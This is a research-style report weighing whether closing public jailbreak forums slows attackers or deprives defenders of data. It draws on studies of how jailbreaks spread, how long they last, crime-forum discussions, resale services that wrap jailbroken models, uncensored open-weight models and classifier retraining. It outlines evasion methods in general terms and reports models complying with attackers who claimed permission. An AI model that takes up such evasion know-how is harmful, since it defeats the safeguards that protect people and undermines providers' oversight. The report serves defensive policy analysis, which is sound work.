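# Does closing public jailbreak forums slow attackers or blind defenders?

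## What are jailbreak-sharing forums, and how are they suppressed?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware, weapons or sexual images of real people. A jailbreak words or arranges such a request so that the model does not refuse it. The term alludes to iPhone owners who got around Apple's restrictions to add their own apps (Fortune, 2023). People who find jailbreaks often post them where others can copy them, including Reddit, Discord, websites that collect prompts, and crime forums. Since late 2025, some large platforms have begun to close these communities or write rules against what they do.

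*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a malicious prompt into two parts, the exploit (the text that fools the model) and the payload (the harmful request). An exploit that works with only one payload is not worth posting, because it is useless to anyone who wants something else. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with many payloads, so a stranger can paste in their own request and change nothing else. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, because writing a new one for every request takes more effort.

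Finding a jailbreak can take many hours. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, pays outsiders to attack its filters so that it can repair them, a practice known as red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which these attackers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against an older version of the filters, they found four jailbreaks that answered all eight in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and the average search took 27 hours by their own count. Against a stronger version, they found one after 100 hours. Anthropic guards these subjects more closely than most, so a jailbreak for milder material presumably takes much less work to find. Forums exist mostly because they let other people copy in a minute what may have taken one person a week to find.

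A provider, meaning a company that runs a model as a service and can see and filter its traffic, can respond in several ways. The slowest is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. Retraining a large model is expensive, and according to Piet and colleagues, the safety training of models in service is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Providers therefore add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can be retrained much more often. Cunningham and colleagues describe a design in which a classifier that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute and determines whether to block them. The finished system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attempts no red-teamer found a jailbreak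 that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. An earlier two-stage version had also withstood the paid attackers, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Providers can also ban users. OpenAI told the magazine WIRED that its measures against users who make explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) include account bans, as Mwende (2025) reported in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*.

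Attacks change over time, and a detector trained on old examples begins to miss new ones, a problem engineers call drift. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of jailbreaks from 2023, then tested it on the following nine months without updating it. Its false negative rate, the share of real attacks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over that period. Defenders therefore need either fresh examples, which the forums can supply, or a way to do without them.

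None of these measures affects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot patch or monitor copies that have already been downloaded. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of "uncensored" models and their use in crime, counted 11,598 such models, 25 of them with over a million downloads each. People who are satisfied with an uncensored model have little need for jailbreaks, so closing a jailbreak forum will not affect them much.

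### Where people share, and who they are

Anyone can read the jailbreaks shared on a public forum without being admitted. Examples include subreddits, which are Reddit's topic communities, and JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. JailbreakChat users uploaded prompts, which passed a brief vetting, and logged-in members voted them up if they worked and down if they failed. Members could change their votes at any time, so a jailbreak that stopped working could fall in the ranking, and newcomers could start with the top-ranked prompts. Piet and colleagues used archived copies of those votes to reconstruct which jailbreaks were popular on each day of 2023.

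Private channels, such as closed Telegram chats and servers on the chat service Discord, admit members by invitation or vetting. Discord also has open servers, so it is both a public and a private venue. *PrompTrend* (2025), which also tracked Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub, attributed 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks to Discord.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground crime forums. Members wanted the models mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users also coached beginners, giving them detailed instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that criminals sell to one another.

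People jailbreak chatbots for different reasons. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Fortune in 2023 that much of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior" in the tradition of the phone hackers of the 1950s, though she could also imagine less playful uses. A survey of roughly 900 chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), found that 28% had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. Three motives were almost equally common: curiosity about the system's limits (14.2% of all respondents), entertainment (13.4%) and wanting specific information (13.2%). Some respondents gave more than one. The survey covered chatbot users in general, and people who have made the effort to join a jailbreak forum may well be keener and more skilled.

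Taking part does not seem to require great skill, however. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats on a range of complexity measures and found that the attempts were not significantly more complex, even in specialised communities.

Professionals read the forums too. Pillar Security, an AI security company, included r/ChatGPTJailbreak and several Discord servers in a list of communities to follow, and recommended the subreddit to "enthusiasts and researchers alike". The group that Microsoft named Storm-2139 is at the other extreme. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), its members bypassed the safeguards on AI services, resold the access, and gave buyers detailed instructions for making harmful material, including nonconsensual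 sexual images of celebrities.

### The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest community discussed in this report. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the community had over 229,000 members and had received no warning. The membership count includes everyone who joined and did not leave, so the number of active posters was surely far smaller. Visitors to the page then found a notice that the community had violated Rule 8.

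Rule 8 is one of the sitewide rules that Reddit's administrators enforce, separate from the rules each community sets for itself. Its short title is "Don't break the site", and it prohibits interference with the normal use of Reddit. It is not obvious how discussing other companies' chatbots interferes with Reddit. In an undated clarification of the rule, Reddit focused on unauthorised scraping, deleted content and accounts created in bulk by scripts or AI, and did not mention jailbreaks.

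A Reddit spokesperson gave a different reason for banning a subreddit. WIRED had found users trading techniques for getting Google's Gemini to undress women in photographs, in a thread whose title advertised how easy it was. One user had posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another had replied with a deepfake. Mwende, who summarised WIRED's findings for the Kenyan newspaper The Star, wrote that Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED raised them. The spokesperson said that the site's rules "prohibit nonconsensual intimate media, including the behavior in question", and that Reddit had banned the subreddit. Mwende did not name it, but a brief in an e-commerce newsletter, Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025), identified r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one of the communities where members swapped such tips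 before the ban.

Reddit gave two reasons, one in a form notice and one through a spokesperson. They rest on different rules, but both may be true. PiunikaWeb reported that some users guessed the posted prompts might spoil the data Reddit supplies to companies such as OpenAI. RoboRhythms' blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* called the ban a deliberate message to people who talk openly about getting around AI safeguards. Neither theory comes with evidence. The explanation involving images is at least supported by a company statement, and it fits Reddit's other actions at the time. In the second half of 2025, Reddit adopted a new tool against nonconsensual intimate images and removed 89.6% more private chat messages on that ground than in the previous half-year.

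Whatever the motive, the step was unusual. Reddit reported that spam accounted for 76.7% of community bans in the same six months, and that 98.4% of the remaining bans were largely due to communities having no moderators. All other reasons combined accounted for fewer than one ban in 200.

PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were "filling up" with the members and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no figures, and no one appears to have measured the migration since. Researchers call such a move displacement and have studied it after earlier Reddit bans on other subjects.

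### Other ways to suppress sharing

Suppression means any measure intended to stop public sharing. The most visible is a platform ban, which removes the forum and usually its archive. Members keep their accounts on other platforms, their saved prompts and one another's usernames.

Platforms can act against individual users through contract terms. X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms with effect from January 15, 2026. In its *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), X told users only that it had added "prohibitions against interfering with the services" and that they were responsible for their prompts and the outputs. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, brought the fuller wording to light, and CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quoted it. Misuse now includes attempts to bypass the platform's controls through "jailbreaking" or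 "prompt engineering, or injection", which the comparable list in the 2024 terms did not mention. Users who break the clause risk losing their accounts. The wording targets people who attack X's own systems, including its chatbot Grok. It does not plainly cover a post on X about how to jailbreak another company's model, though nervous users may not draw that distinction. X revised its terms again in October 2026, but its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change on this point, so the clause has presumably stayed.

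Providers write similar conditions into their own contracts. An earlier version of the *Terms of Service* of xAI, which develops Grok, prohibited interference with the service "or its safety systems". Such a term is easy to adopt, but it has an effect only when the company can link a jailbreak to an account and cares enough to act.

A seizure takes infrastructure away by court order, and the clearest example involving jailbreaks is the case against Storm-2139. Microsoft sued in the Eastern District of Virginia in December 2024. Its proposed amended complaint relied on trademark law and the federal laws against computer intrusion and circumventing copyright protection. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft take over a website connected to the group, as The Record reported. Members began to accuse one another. Some published the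 names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft. The company said the disruption helped it investigate further. This is Microsoft's account of its own success, and it concerns a business that sold illicit access. Its members faced legal jeopardy, so hobbyists who lose a subreddit have much less reason than they did to inform on each other.

An arrest removes a person, along with their skills and contacts. But it requires a crime, and posting a jailbreak is often not one. PiunikaWeb says the practice has spent years in a legal grey area. Police are therefore more likely to arrest sellers than hobbyists.

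Instead of using any of these methods, investigators or researchers can infiltrate a forum, watching it covertly or even running it, and leave it open. Microsoft evidently had some view inside Storm-2139, since Tech Monitor reported that after the seizure, members grew more worried in their private channels about the legal consequences. The drawback of infiltration is that members go on teaching one another while the infiltrator watches.

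### The two effects to compare

When a public forum closes, attackers lose a place where one person's discovery reaches thousands, where votes and comments show which jailbreaks still work, and where beginners find help. Defenders lose a view of current attacks and a supply of labelled examples for training. Providers can still examine their own traffic and hire red-teamers, but outside researchers have fewer substitutes. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test their detectors on providers' real traffic, but privacy restrictions ruled that out, so they built their collection from publicly shared attacks. They could hardly have measured drift if those attacks had been shared privately in 2023.

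A rough way to compare the two effects of closing a forum is to multiply the number of people who hold a working jailbreak by the jailbreak's lifetime, the time from its first use until the provider blocks it. A closure should reduce the number of holders, because fewer people hear of each jailbreak, but it may lengthen the lifetime, because the provider also hears of it later. If the number of holders halves and the lifetime doubles, the closure has gained nothing by this measure. The measure's main weakness is that it counts all holders equally, so a closure would score well if it kept a jailbreak from a thousand casual users but let ten determined criminals use it for longer. For open-weight models, the lifetime hardly matters, because nobody can block a jailbreak on copies that have already been released.

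A platform may have good reasons for a ban that are unrelated to its effect on attackers or defenders. The trade in fake bikini pictures harmed the women in the photographs whether or not readers learned new techniques from the thread, and that harm was reason enough for Reddit to act. The closure has the same consequences for attackers and defenders whatever the motive.

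## How do attackers learn from one another, in public and in private?

On a jailbreak forum, one person finds a wording that works and posts it. Others copy it, report whether it worked for them, vote on it and change it, and the better versions spread to other sites until the provider blocks them. One persistent person can do some of this alone, but the rest needs a crowd. Closing a forum hurts attackers mainly by disrupting the steps that need a crowd, and only if a private group or a paid service cannot take over.

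### What a crowd adds

The fullest record of this cycle comes from ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own tags.

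Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. Only 28 accounts posted and refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest, a Discord user, shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days and quickly carried them over from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Someone that persistent would probably continue in a private chat if public forums closed. The one-time posters are more likely to stop sharing, because someone with a single find has little reason to apply to a vetted group to share it. At one jailbreak each, these 632 accounts could have supplied up to 45% of the collection, compared with about 18% at most from the 28 regulars.

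Attackers can copy jailbreaks by reading a forum, with hardly any conversation. In late 2023 r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and 183 accounts had posted the 225 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found there, or roughly one poster for every 74 members. People also copy when they write their own prompts. In the user study *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 of the 43 participants in the expert groups imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same cover stories and character names. Closing a forum stops its supply of new examples, but its former readers still remember the old patterns.

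A crowd probably helps attackers most by testing jailbreaks. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and providers change their models without notice, so a single success is weak evidence that a jailbreak will work again. Shen and colleagues found that the comments under jailbreak posts were often about whether the prompt worked. Criminals want the same information quickly. According to the security company ZeroFox, a member of the crime forum ReHub claimed on June 10, 2026 to have bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, one day after its release. On another forum, Exploit, someone asked whether anybody had tested a jailbreak on the new models yet. A small group can also test jailbreaks, particularly if it automates the work, but it has to pay for the queries and risk its own accounts.

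By contrast, one person can change a jailbreak alone. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. The most effective ones still worked 47.7% of the time, which rose to 85.7% when the researchers altered a tenth of the words. Providers have since added classifiers trained to recognise variants, so rewording presumably achieves less today.

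A crowd does add variety at this stage. Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 families of similar text. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and a typical one appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. On average, the bigger families appeared in seven places, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that users spread a jailbreak when it works, which produces more variants and keeps people interested. That is plausible, although a catchy name and an early start may have helped some families as much as effectiveness did.

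The jailbreaks in the large families worked. Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade, asking each question five times. The jailbreaks got GPT-3.5 to answer 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one did so 99.8% of the time. Five of them exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, and the best reached 91% on Google's PaLM 2. These rates somewhat overstate the danger, because the forbidden subjects included legal and financial advice, which the models often gave without any jailbreak.

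An open forum also gives beginners people willing to teach them. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, the newest and the longest-standing chatbot users jailbroke more often than those in between, and a public forum lets these two groups meet. Nobody has measured how much the newcomers learn there. The closest comparison is *It Takes a Forum* (2026), which studied an online community that makes fake sexual images of real people without their consent. Of 172 named users who posted such images, 71 (41%) had started in another role, such as asking others to make them. The true share may be higher, because anyone who had learned before the data collection began was counted as a creator from the start.

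Users of that forum who had dealt with its "educators", members who guide others, were more likely to become creators themselves. Teaching may not fully explain this, since the keenest beginners may have been the ones who sought out teachers. The comparison with jailbreaks is also loose, because making these images involves installing software and training small add-on models, which takes instruction, whereas anyone can paste in a jailbreak without understanding it. Losing teachers would therefore matter most to people who want to write new jailbreaks or run their own models.

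### Weaker prompts by 2025

By 2025, prompts from public forums seemed to work much less well. *PrompTrend* collected 352 candidate jailbreaks between January and May 2025 and reduced them to 198 distinct ones. The researchers then rewrote each one in 71 ways, for instance by translating or encoding it, and tested the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

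This 2.0% can't be compared directly with the 68.5% from 2023 to measure progress in safety. Many of the 71 rewrites may have ruined prompts that worked as originally posted. *PrompTrend*'s figure also covers everything it had collected, while the 68.5% covers only jailbreaks from the 11 largest families. A smaller set of 22,152 tests in the same paper gave success rates of 11% for jailbreaks rated low-risk and 17% for those rated moderate, so the result evidently depends a good deal on how one counts. But even the higher figures are far below those from 2023, and forum members' complaints also suggest that jailbreaks now succeed less often.

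Discord supplied 85 of the 198 jailbreaks, and they succeeded slightly more often than the rest, at 2.8%. *PrompTrend* credits Discord's live chat, which lets users test a prompt together and adjust it within minutes. The study is weak evidence for the implication that jailbreaks begin on Discord, because it took one snapshot and did not follow any jailbreak from site to site. It also covered only public, English-language venues, so a prompt it first found on Discord may have spent weeks in a private chat beforehand.

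The study's findings on transfer between models are more useful for judging how much attackers would lose if a forum closed. Only about 12 of the 71 ways of rewriting a prompt succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one company's models. Even a universal jailbreak, which works with many requests, may work on only a few models. Attackers therefore have to experiment on each model separately, and a forum with thousands of members can cover far more models than a group of ten. A small group that cares about only one model loses less by working without a forum.

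### What crime-forum members have said since 2024

Subreddits and open Discord servers attract many people who jailbreak for fun. To study people with criminal aims, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels. They kept every thread that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "prompt" and began from November 2022 onward, when ChatGPT was released. This left 97,895 threads up to December 10, 2025.

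There were too many threads to read them all, so the researchers combined several methods. Software grouped the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers examined 11 about AI, including one on WormGPT and jailbreaks. None of the 11 exceeded 100 threads in a month, which is few for such a large archive, though the software left many threads unsorted. Two researchers then read a sample of 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 across topics, and an open-weight language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the two also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

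The threads that the model picked were longer and more detailed, but on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they came from a small group of people who were especially interested in AI coding. The random samples showed more ordinary activity. Security companies that publish striking examples from crime forums may also give a misleading picture, because they rarely write about typical threads.

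Hughes and colleagues found that early success with jailbreaks gave way to frustration after late 2024. Members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days to a week, although many thought the Chinese model DeepSeek was less strict than its American rivals. When the researchers extended the study to a total of 175,290 threads, up to July 10, 2026, they found that members still cared a great deal about jailbreaking but their methods had become more elaborate. The researchers take this as a sign that the companies' countermeasures are working fairly well.

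The best available estimate of how long jailbreaks last on crime forums is "a few days to a week", but it is uncertain. It is based on complaints, and people are more likely to post when a jailbreak stops working than while it still works. Some jailbreaks may have failed because the provider updated the model for unrelated reasons. The estimate also covers only jailbreaks that had reached an open forum, where the provider's staff could read them too. A jailbreak shared privately among three people might last far longer and never appear in the complaints.

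This figure is also hard to compare with 2023. Shen and colleagues report that one highly effective jailbreak had been online for over 240 days, but a prompt can stay on a website long after it has stopped working. Their main tests used fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so they do not show how long the prompt worked for ordinary users. Lifetimes have probably become shorter, given how forum members' mood has changed, but nobody has measured by how much.

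Some members responded to the short lifetimes of jailbreaks by switching to open-weight models, which nobody can patch, and sharing well-known jailbreaks for those. These models are slower and weaker, and they need expensive hardware. The switch also limits what closing a forum can achieve, because jailbreaks for open-weight models stay useful to anyone who saved a copy, while those for ChatGPT lose most of their value within weeks.

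### A noticeboard more than a workshop

Hughes and colleagues saw members of crime forums ask for jailbreaks and pass them on, but saw little of the joint work on prompts that keeps communities for AI images and music going. This differs from the common description of jailbreak forums as places where a crowd improves a prompt together. If the finding is right, closing a crime forum mostly interrupts how jailbreaks spread, and people continue to invent them elsewhere.

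The security company Sophos describes a more active exchange in the same scene. Its *AI in the underground* reports that new channels about AI keep appearing on crime forums, and that self-described experienced users share prompt templates and lessons learned with people who ask for help. Sophos chose its examples and gives no totals, so its account cannot show how common such exchanges are. The two accounts can both be true, since a few experienced people can give templates to many others without anyone working together.

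Hobbyist communities may differ from crime forums, whose members want to make money and treat a jailbreak as one tool among many. r/ChatGPTJailbreak was devoted to jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the real innovation may be happening in communities devoted to AI experimentation, so their finding is weaker evidence about a subreddit than about the forums they read.

They also found that newcomers to crime forums value the company as much as the knowledge. Members complained about posts written by chatbots and said they came to talk to people. One member described jailbreaking as a kind of social engineering, the old hackers' skill of talking someone into giving up information, which members already admire. A list of prompts can't easily replace this company. A private channel can offer it too, perhaps more of it, but only to those who get in.

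### How much the safeguards slow people down

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards create useful friction even when people can get around them. A method that fails within a week is a poor basis for a business, because the owner has to keep finding new methods. They also point to people who sold fake nude pictures as a service, one of whom charged $1 per picture and $75 for 90 in 2023. Customers would hardly pay for pictures they could easily make themselves, so the researchers suggest that tracking such prices over time could show whether safeguards are becoming stronger or weaker.

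For Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, security researchers studied how attackers had used AI. In most cases the attacker told the model that the work was permitted, and it complied. The researchers found no elaborate tricks. One attacker who met resistance switched to an uncensored model, which finished the task.

Both findings can be true, because they concern different people and different requests. Talos studied attackers who had already got useful work out of AI, while Hughes and colleagues read posts by anyone who chose to write, including many who had failed. Much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming or resembles legitimate security testing. A model is unlikely to refuse such requests, so nobody needs a forum to get them answered. Hughes and colleagues note that experienced coders mostly use chatbots where they would once have searched the web, and need no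 jailbreak for that. Closing jailbreak forums would barely affect these people, but it would affect those who want something that a model can easily identify as harmful.

The Cambridge data come from forums that anyone can join, so they leave out a potentially large group: people who talk only in private or in invitation-only groups. Professional criminals may be among them, and Sophos likewise warns that some may be exploring AI quietly. Some communities may also have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. Hughes and colleagues reply that any breakthrough should have led to tools and services for sale on the forums, and they found no such market.

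This reply is stronger for malware than for jailbreaks. A person who sells a program can sell it many times. A jailbreak is just text, so the first buyer can repost it, and each additional user makes the provider more likely to notice it. Someone who has a good jailbreak therefore has reason to keep quiet about it or to sell its results without showing the text.

Forum members may also stop discussing a technique because they have mastered it. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, and they think this happened because the methods had matured and people no longer needed to ask. A drop in threads about jailbreaks could likewise be mistaken for a sign that attackers are failing, so members' complaints are better evidence of whether jailbreaks still work than the number of threads.

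### Buying access instead of learning

People who cannot find a free jailbreak can buy accounts, prompts or expert help. The simplest purchase is another account. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively trade in chatbot accounts, and Sophos found sellers offering keys that let software use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A resold account replaces one that the provider has banned, so failed attempts set an attacker back less, but it does not get past any safeguard. The security company ReliaQuest also lists jailbreak prompts for the leading models among the goods on sale. According to Sophos, more people on crime forums have offered since January 2026 to employ or partner with specialists who can operate AI for them.

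Attackers can also pay for a service that does the jailbreaking for them. Its owner rents a mainstream model, adds a hidden jailbreak to every request and sells the answers. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* described one such service, which ran on Grok and appeared on BreachForums in February 2025. ThreatDown, a security company that examined many of these services, reports in *Cybercrime in the Age of AI* (2026) that most "criminal AI" is a jailbroken mainstream model, resold access or a plain scam. Models that criminals have trained from scratch are extremely rare.

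One of these shops, Kriminal, is on the open web and indexed by Google, with paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. It claims more than 2,300 active users and denies being a jailbreak on top of somebody else's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found Grok listed as its main model, with others in supporting roles. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported the findings on August 19. ThreatDown argues that such a business is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation, so the payment company, for example, can't see what a payment was for.

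A service of this kind can let thousands of people use a jailbreak that only its owner has read. Customers don't learn how the jailbreak works, so they have to start again if the service closes, whereas former forum members still have the prompts they saved. But the owner's advantage can be small. Hughes and colleagues quote people who claimed to have developed one much-publicised criminal chatbot. When they left the market in 2024, they admitted that anyone could do as well with a well-known jailbreak. Customers were paying mostly for convenience. That convenience should become more valuable if closures make free jailbreaks harder to find, though nobody has shown that sales rose after a ban.

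Uncensored open-weight models are a more durable substitute. Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that Sophos found an advertisement for a service called Luciferus on the Exploit forum on August 24, 2026. The seller offered it for $35 to $75 a month as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, though the service's website listed lower prices. The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is built on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Sophos's researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied the code, which they did not run.

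A service like Luciferus lasts longer than a jailbreak because no provider controls the seller's access to the model. Alibaba also never sees requests to Luciferus if the seller runs a copy of Qwen, whereas requests to Kriminal pass through xAI's systems, where staff could in principle find them.

Customers can also download uncensored models themselves, without a seller. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their makers advertised as free of guardrails, and put their downloads at more than 22 million in 30 days. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* traced how models descend from one another and counted more of them, a third of which had also spread to five other hosting sites. It also identified 52 web services that run on uncensored models and 229 free programs on GitHub. Most of these programs offered uncensored chat, and some could do erotic role-play. One of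 the web services, Muah.AI, reportedly has over 14,000 active users.

Download figures are weak evidence of crime. The most downloaded model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, with 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer released without moderation and that researchers and companies use all the time. But the figures do show that uncensored models are easy to get, and such a model may be good enough for erotic text or simple malicious code. People who need the abilities of the strongest models have no such substitute, because the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

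### Secrecy and the "Anarchy" prompts

The best-documented attempt to keep jailbreaks secret also dates from 2023 and involved a family of prompts that Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy". In their collection, jailbreaks usually began on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average, but Anarchy took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay seems to have been deliberate, because members had asked others on Discord not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected. From September 2023 the usual pattern of spread from Reddit and Discord to websites weakened, as websites came to supply about three-quarters of all jailbreaks and two large families appeared only on the site FlowGPT.

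This secrecy slowed learning for Reddit readers, who waited almost five months. It is less clear whether the secrecy protected the method. Shen and colleagues found Anarchy prompts from April 3 to September 9, 2023, so the prompts reached Reddit only about 17 days before their last appearance. Publicity may have led OpenAI to block them, or members may have stopped guarding them because they were already failing.

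The secretive family also did not last unusually long. Eight of the ten other large families had longer spans, three of them over 270 days. This comparison is shaky too, because the dates show when people posted the prompts, and a group that tries to keep a secret will post less. The secret was not especially well kept. Shen and colleagues had found the Discord servers through a public directory, and OpenAI's staff could have done the same.

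A properly closed group would hide its prompts better, but it would have fewer people to test and vary them. How much that matters depends on the group. Ten skilled people who attack one model and can automate their tests may lose little. Beginners would probably be stuck as soon as their first jailbreak failed. Secrecy therefore seems to slow learning most for outsiders and for those who know least, while any protection goes to the group's members.

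*PrompTrend* suggests that the most dangerous jailbreaks stay private, in criminal forums or state programmes, because none of the 198 it collected scored above 47 on its 100-point risk scale. But it collected nothing from private channels, so it could not check this. The scores could also be low because more dangerous jailbreaks do not exist, or because the scale makes high scores hard to reach.

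Selling access to a hidden jailbreak also risks exposing it. When ThreatDown's researchers asked Kriminal what instructions it was running under, it gave them the whole hidden prompt, a single block of text that the service adds to every request. ThreatDown cautions that such a service can be built to report anything, but other answers from Kriminal matched the site's code. Any paying customer could have asked the same question, and xAI could find every request containing that block by searching its traffic. A jailbreak with thousands of paying users is much easier to discover than one shared by a few friends, even if nobody posts it on a forum.

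Testing whether private jailbreaks last longer requires knowing when each one was first used and when it stopped working, including those that never leaked. Forum data cannot supply those dates. Once providers find a jailbreak, they could reconstruct some of the dates by searching old traffic for it, if they kept the records.

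## How much do shared jailbreaks improve defences?

A jailbreak posted on a forum helps defenders only once someone turns it into training data for a filter. That work is now fast and mostly automatic, and it needs few examples. Forums therefore help defenders mainly by showing them a new kind of attack early, and the hundreds of copies that follow help much less.

### From a forum post to a filter

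Someone first has to decide whether each post is a jailbreak, because forum users' tags are unreliable. Piet and colleagues went through 2,674 posts from Shen and colleagues' collection and kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036 posts from the site FlowGPT, mostly long role-play stories that could not be used with any other request. Other posts were harmless prompts, harmful questions with no jailbreak attached, or notes on how to use a prompt. Software could classify only some of the posts, and the researchers sorted 1,320 by hand.

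The next step is to separate the exploit from the harmful request it carries. A classifier trained on whole prompts may learn to detect the request, and then miss the same exploit when it carries a different one. Most of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues kept had a blank for the request, and they filled each blank with a different harmful request so that the detector could not memorise common phrases. If a jailbreak already contains a request, a small language model can usually separate the two, and GPT-4o-mini did this correctly 95% of the time.

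A language model then writes variants. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a chatbot filter. Staff write a description of the new technique and collect at least 30 examples. The model works out rewriting rules from them and applies the rules to ordinary requests from ten categories of harm. Each round yields about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless.

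The harmless half of the training examples prevents false alarms. If every example in an unusual style is an attack, the classifier learns that the style is dangerous and blocks harmless requests written that way. Sangfor's system therefore writes harmless requests in the same style as the attacks, and requires 20% to 30% of them to be borderline cases. Engineers then retrain the classifier and test it on harmless prompts. They can also adjust the score at which it blocks a prompt, accepting more missed attacks for fewer false alarms or the reverse.

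At Sangfor, the whole cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In the two months after Sangfor adopted the system in April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Some of these threats involved new subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks.

Sangfor's staff look for new techniques in security forums, customer feedback, the company's own red-teaming and recent research papers. Ming and colleagues do not say how much each source contributes. They cite published studies for all three jailbreak techniques they tested, so the staff could have learned of those without reading a forum.

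### Ten months of public jailbreaks

The JailbreaksOverTime dataset offers the best test of how much a detector gains from keeping up with new attacks. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Only about 900 of the jailbreaks are dated posts. Piet and colleagues simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten a day from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat. On average, half of the draws were meant to represent novices, who chose exploits in proportion to their net votes. The rest represented experienced users, who chose exploits in proportion to how fast their votes were rising. Much of the drift in the dataset therefore reflects changes in which exploits were popular on one website.

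Detectors should be compared at the same false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts they wrongly flag, because a detector can always catch more attacks by flagging more prompts. The rise in missed attacks from 0.2% to 5.5%, described earlier, was measured at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that same rate, the detector trained only on the first month missed about 4% of attacks over the whole period.

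Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's prompts and retrained it weekly on everything collected so far, treating its labels as correct. The share of attacks it missed fell to 0.3%, with the false positive rate still at 0.1%. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better. The researchers attribute this to attacks changing slowly enough from week to week for the detector to recognise nearly all the new ones.

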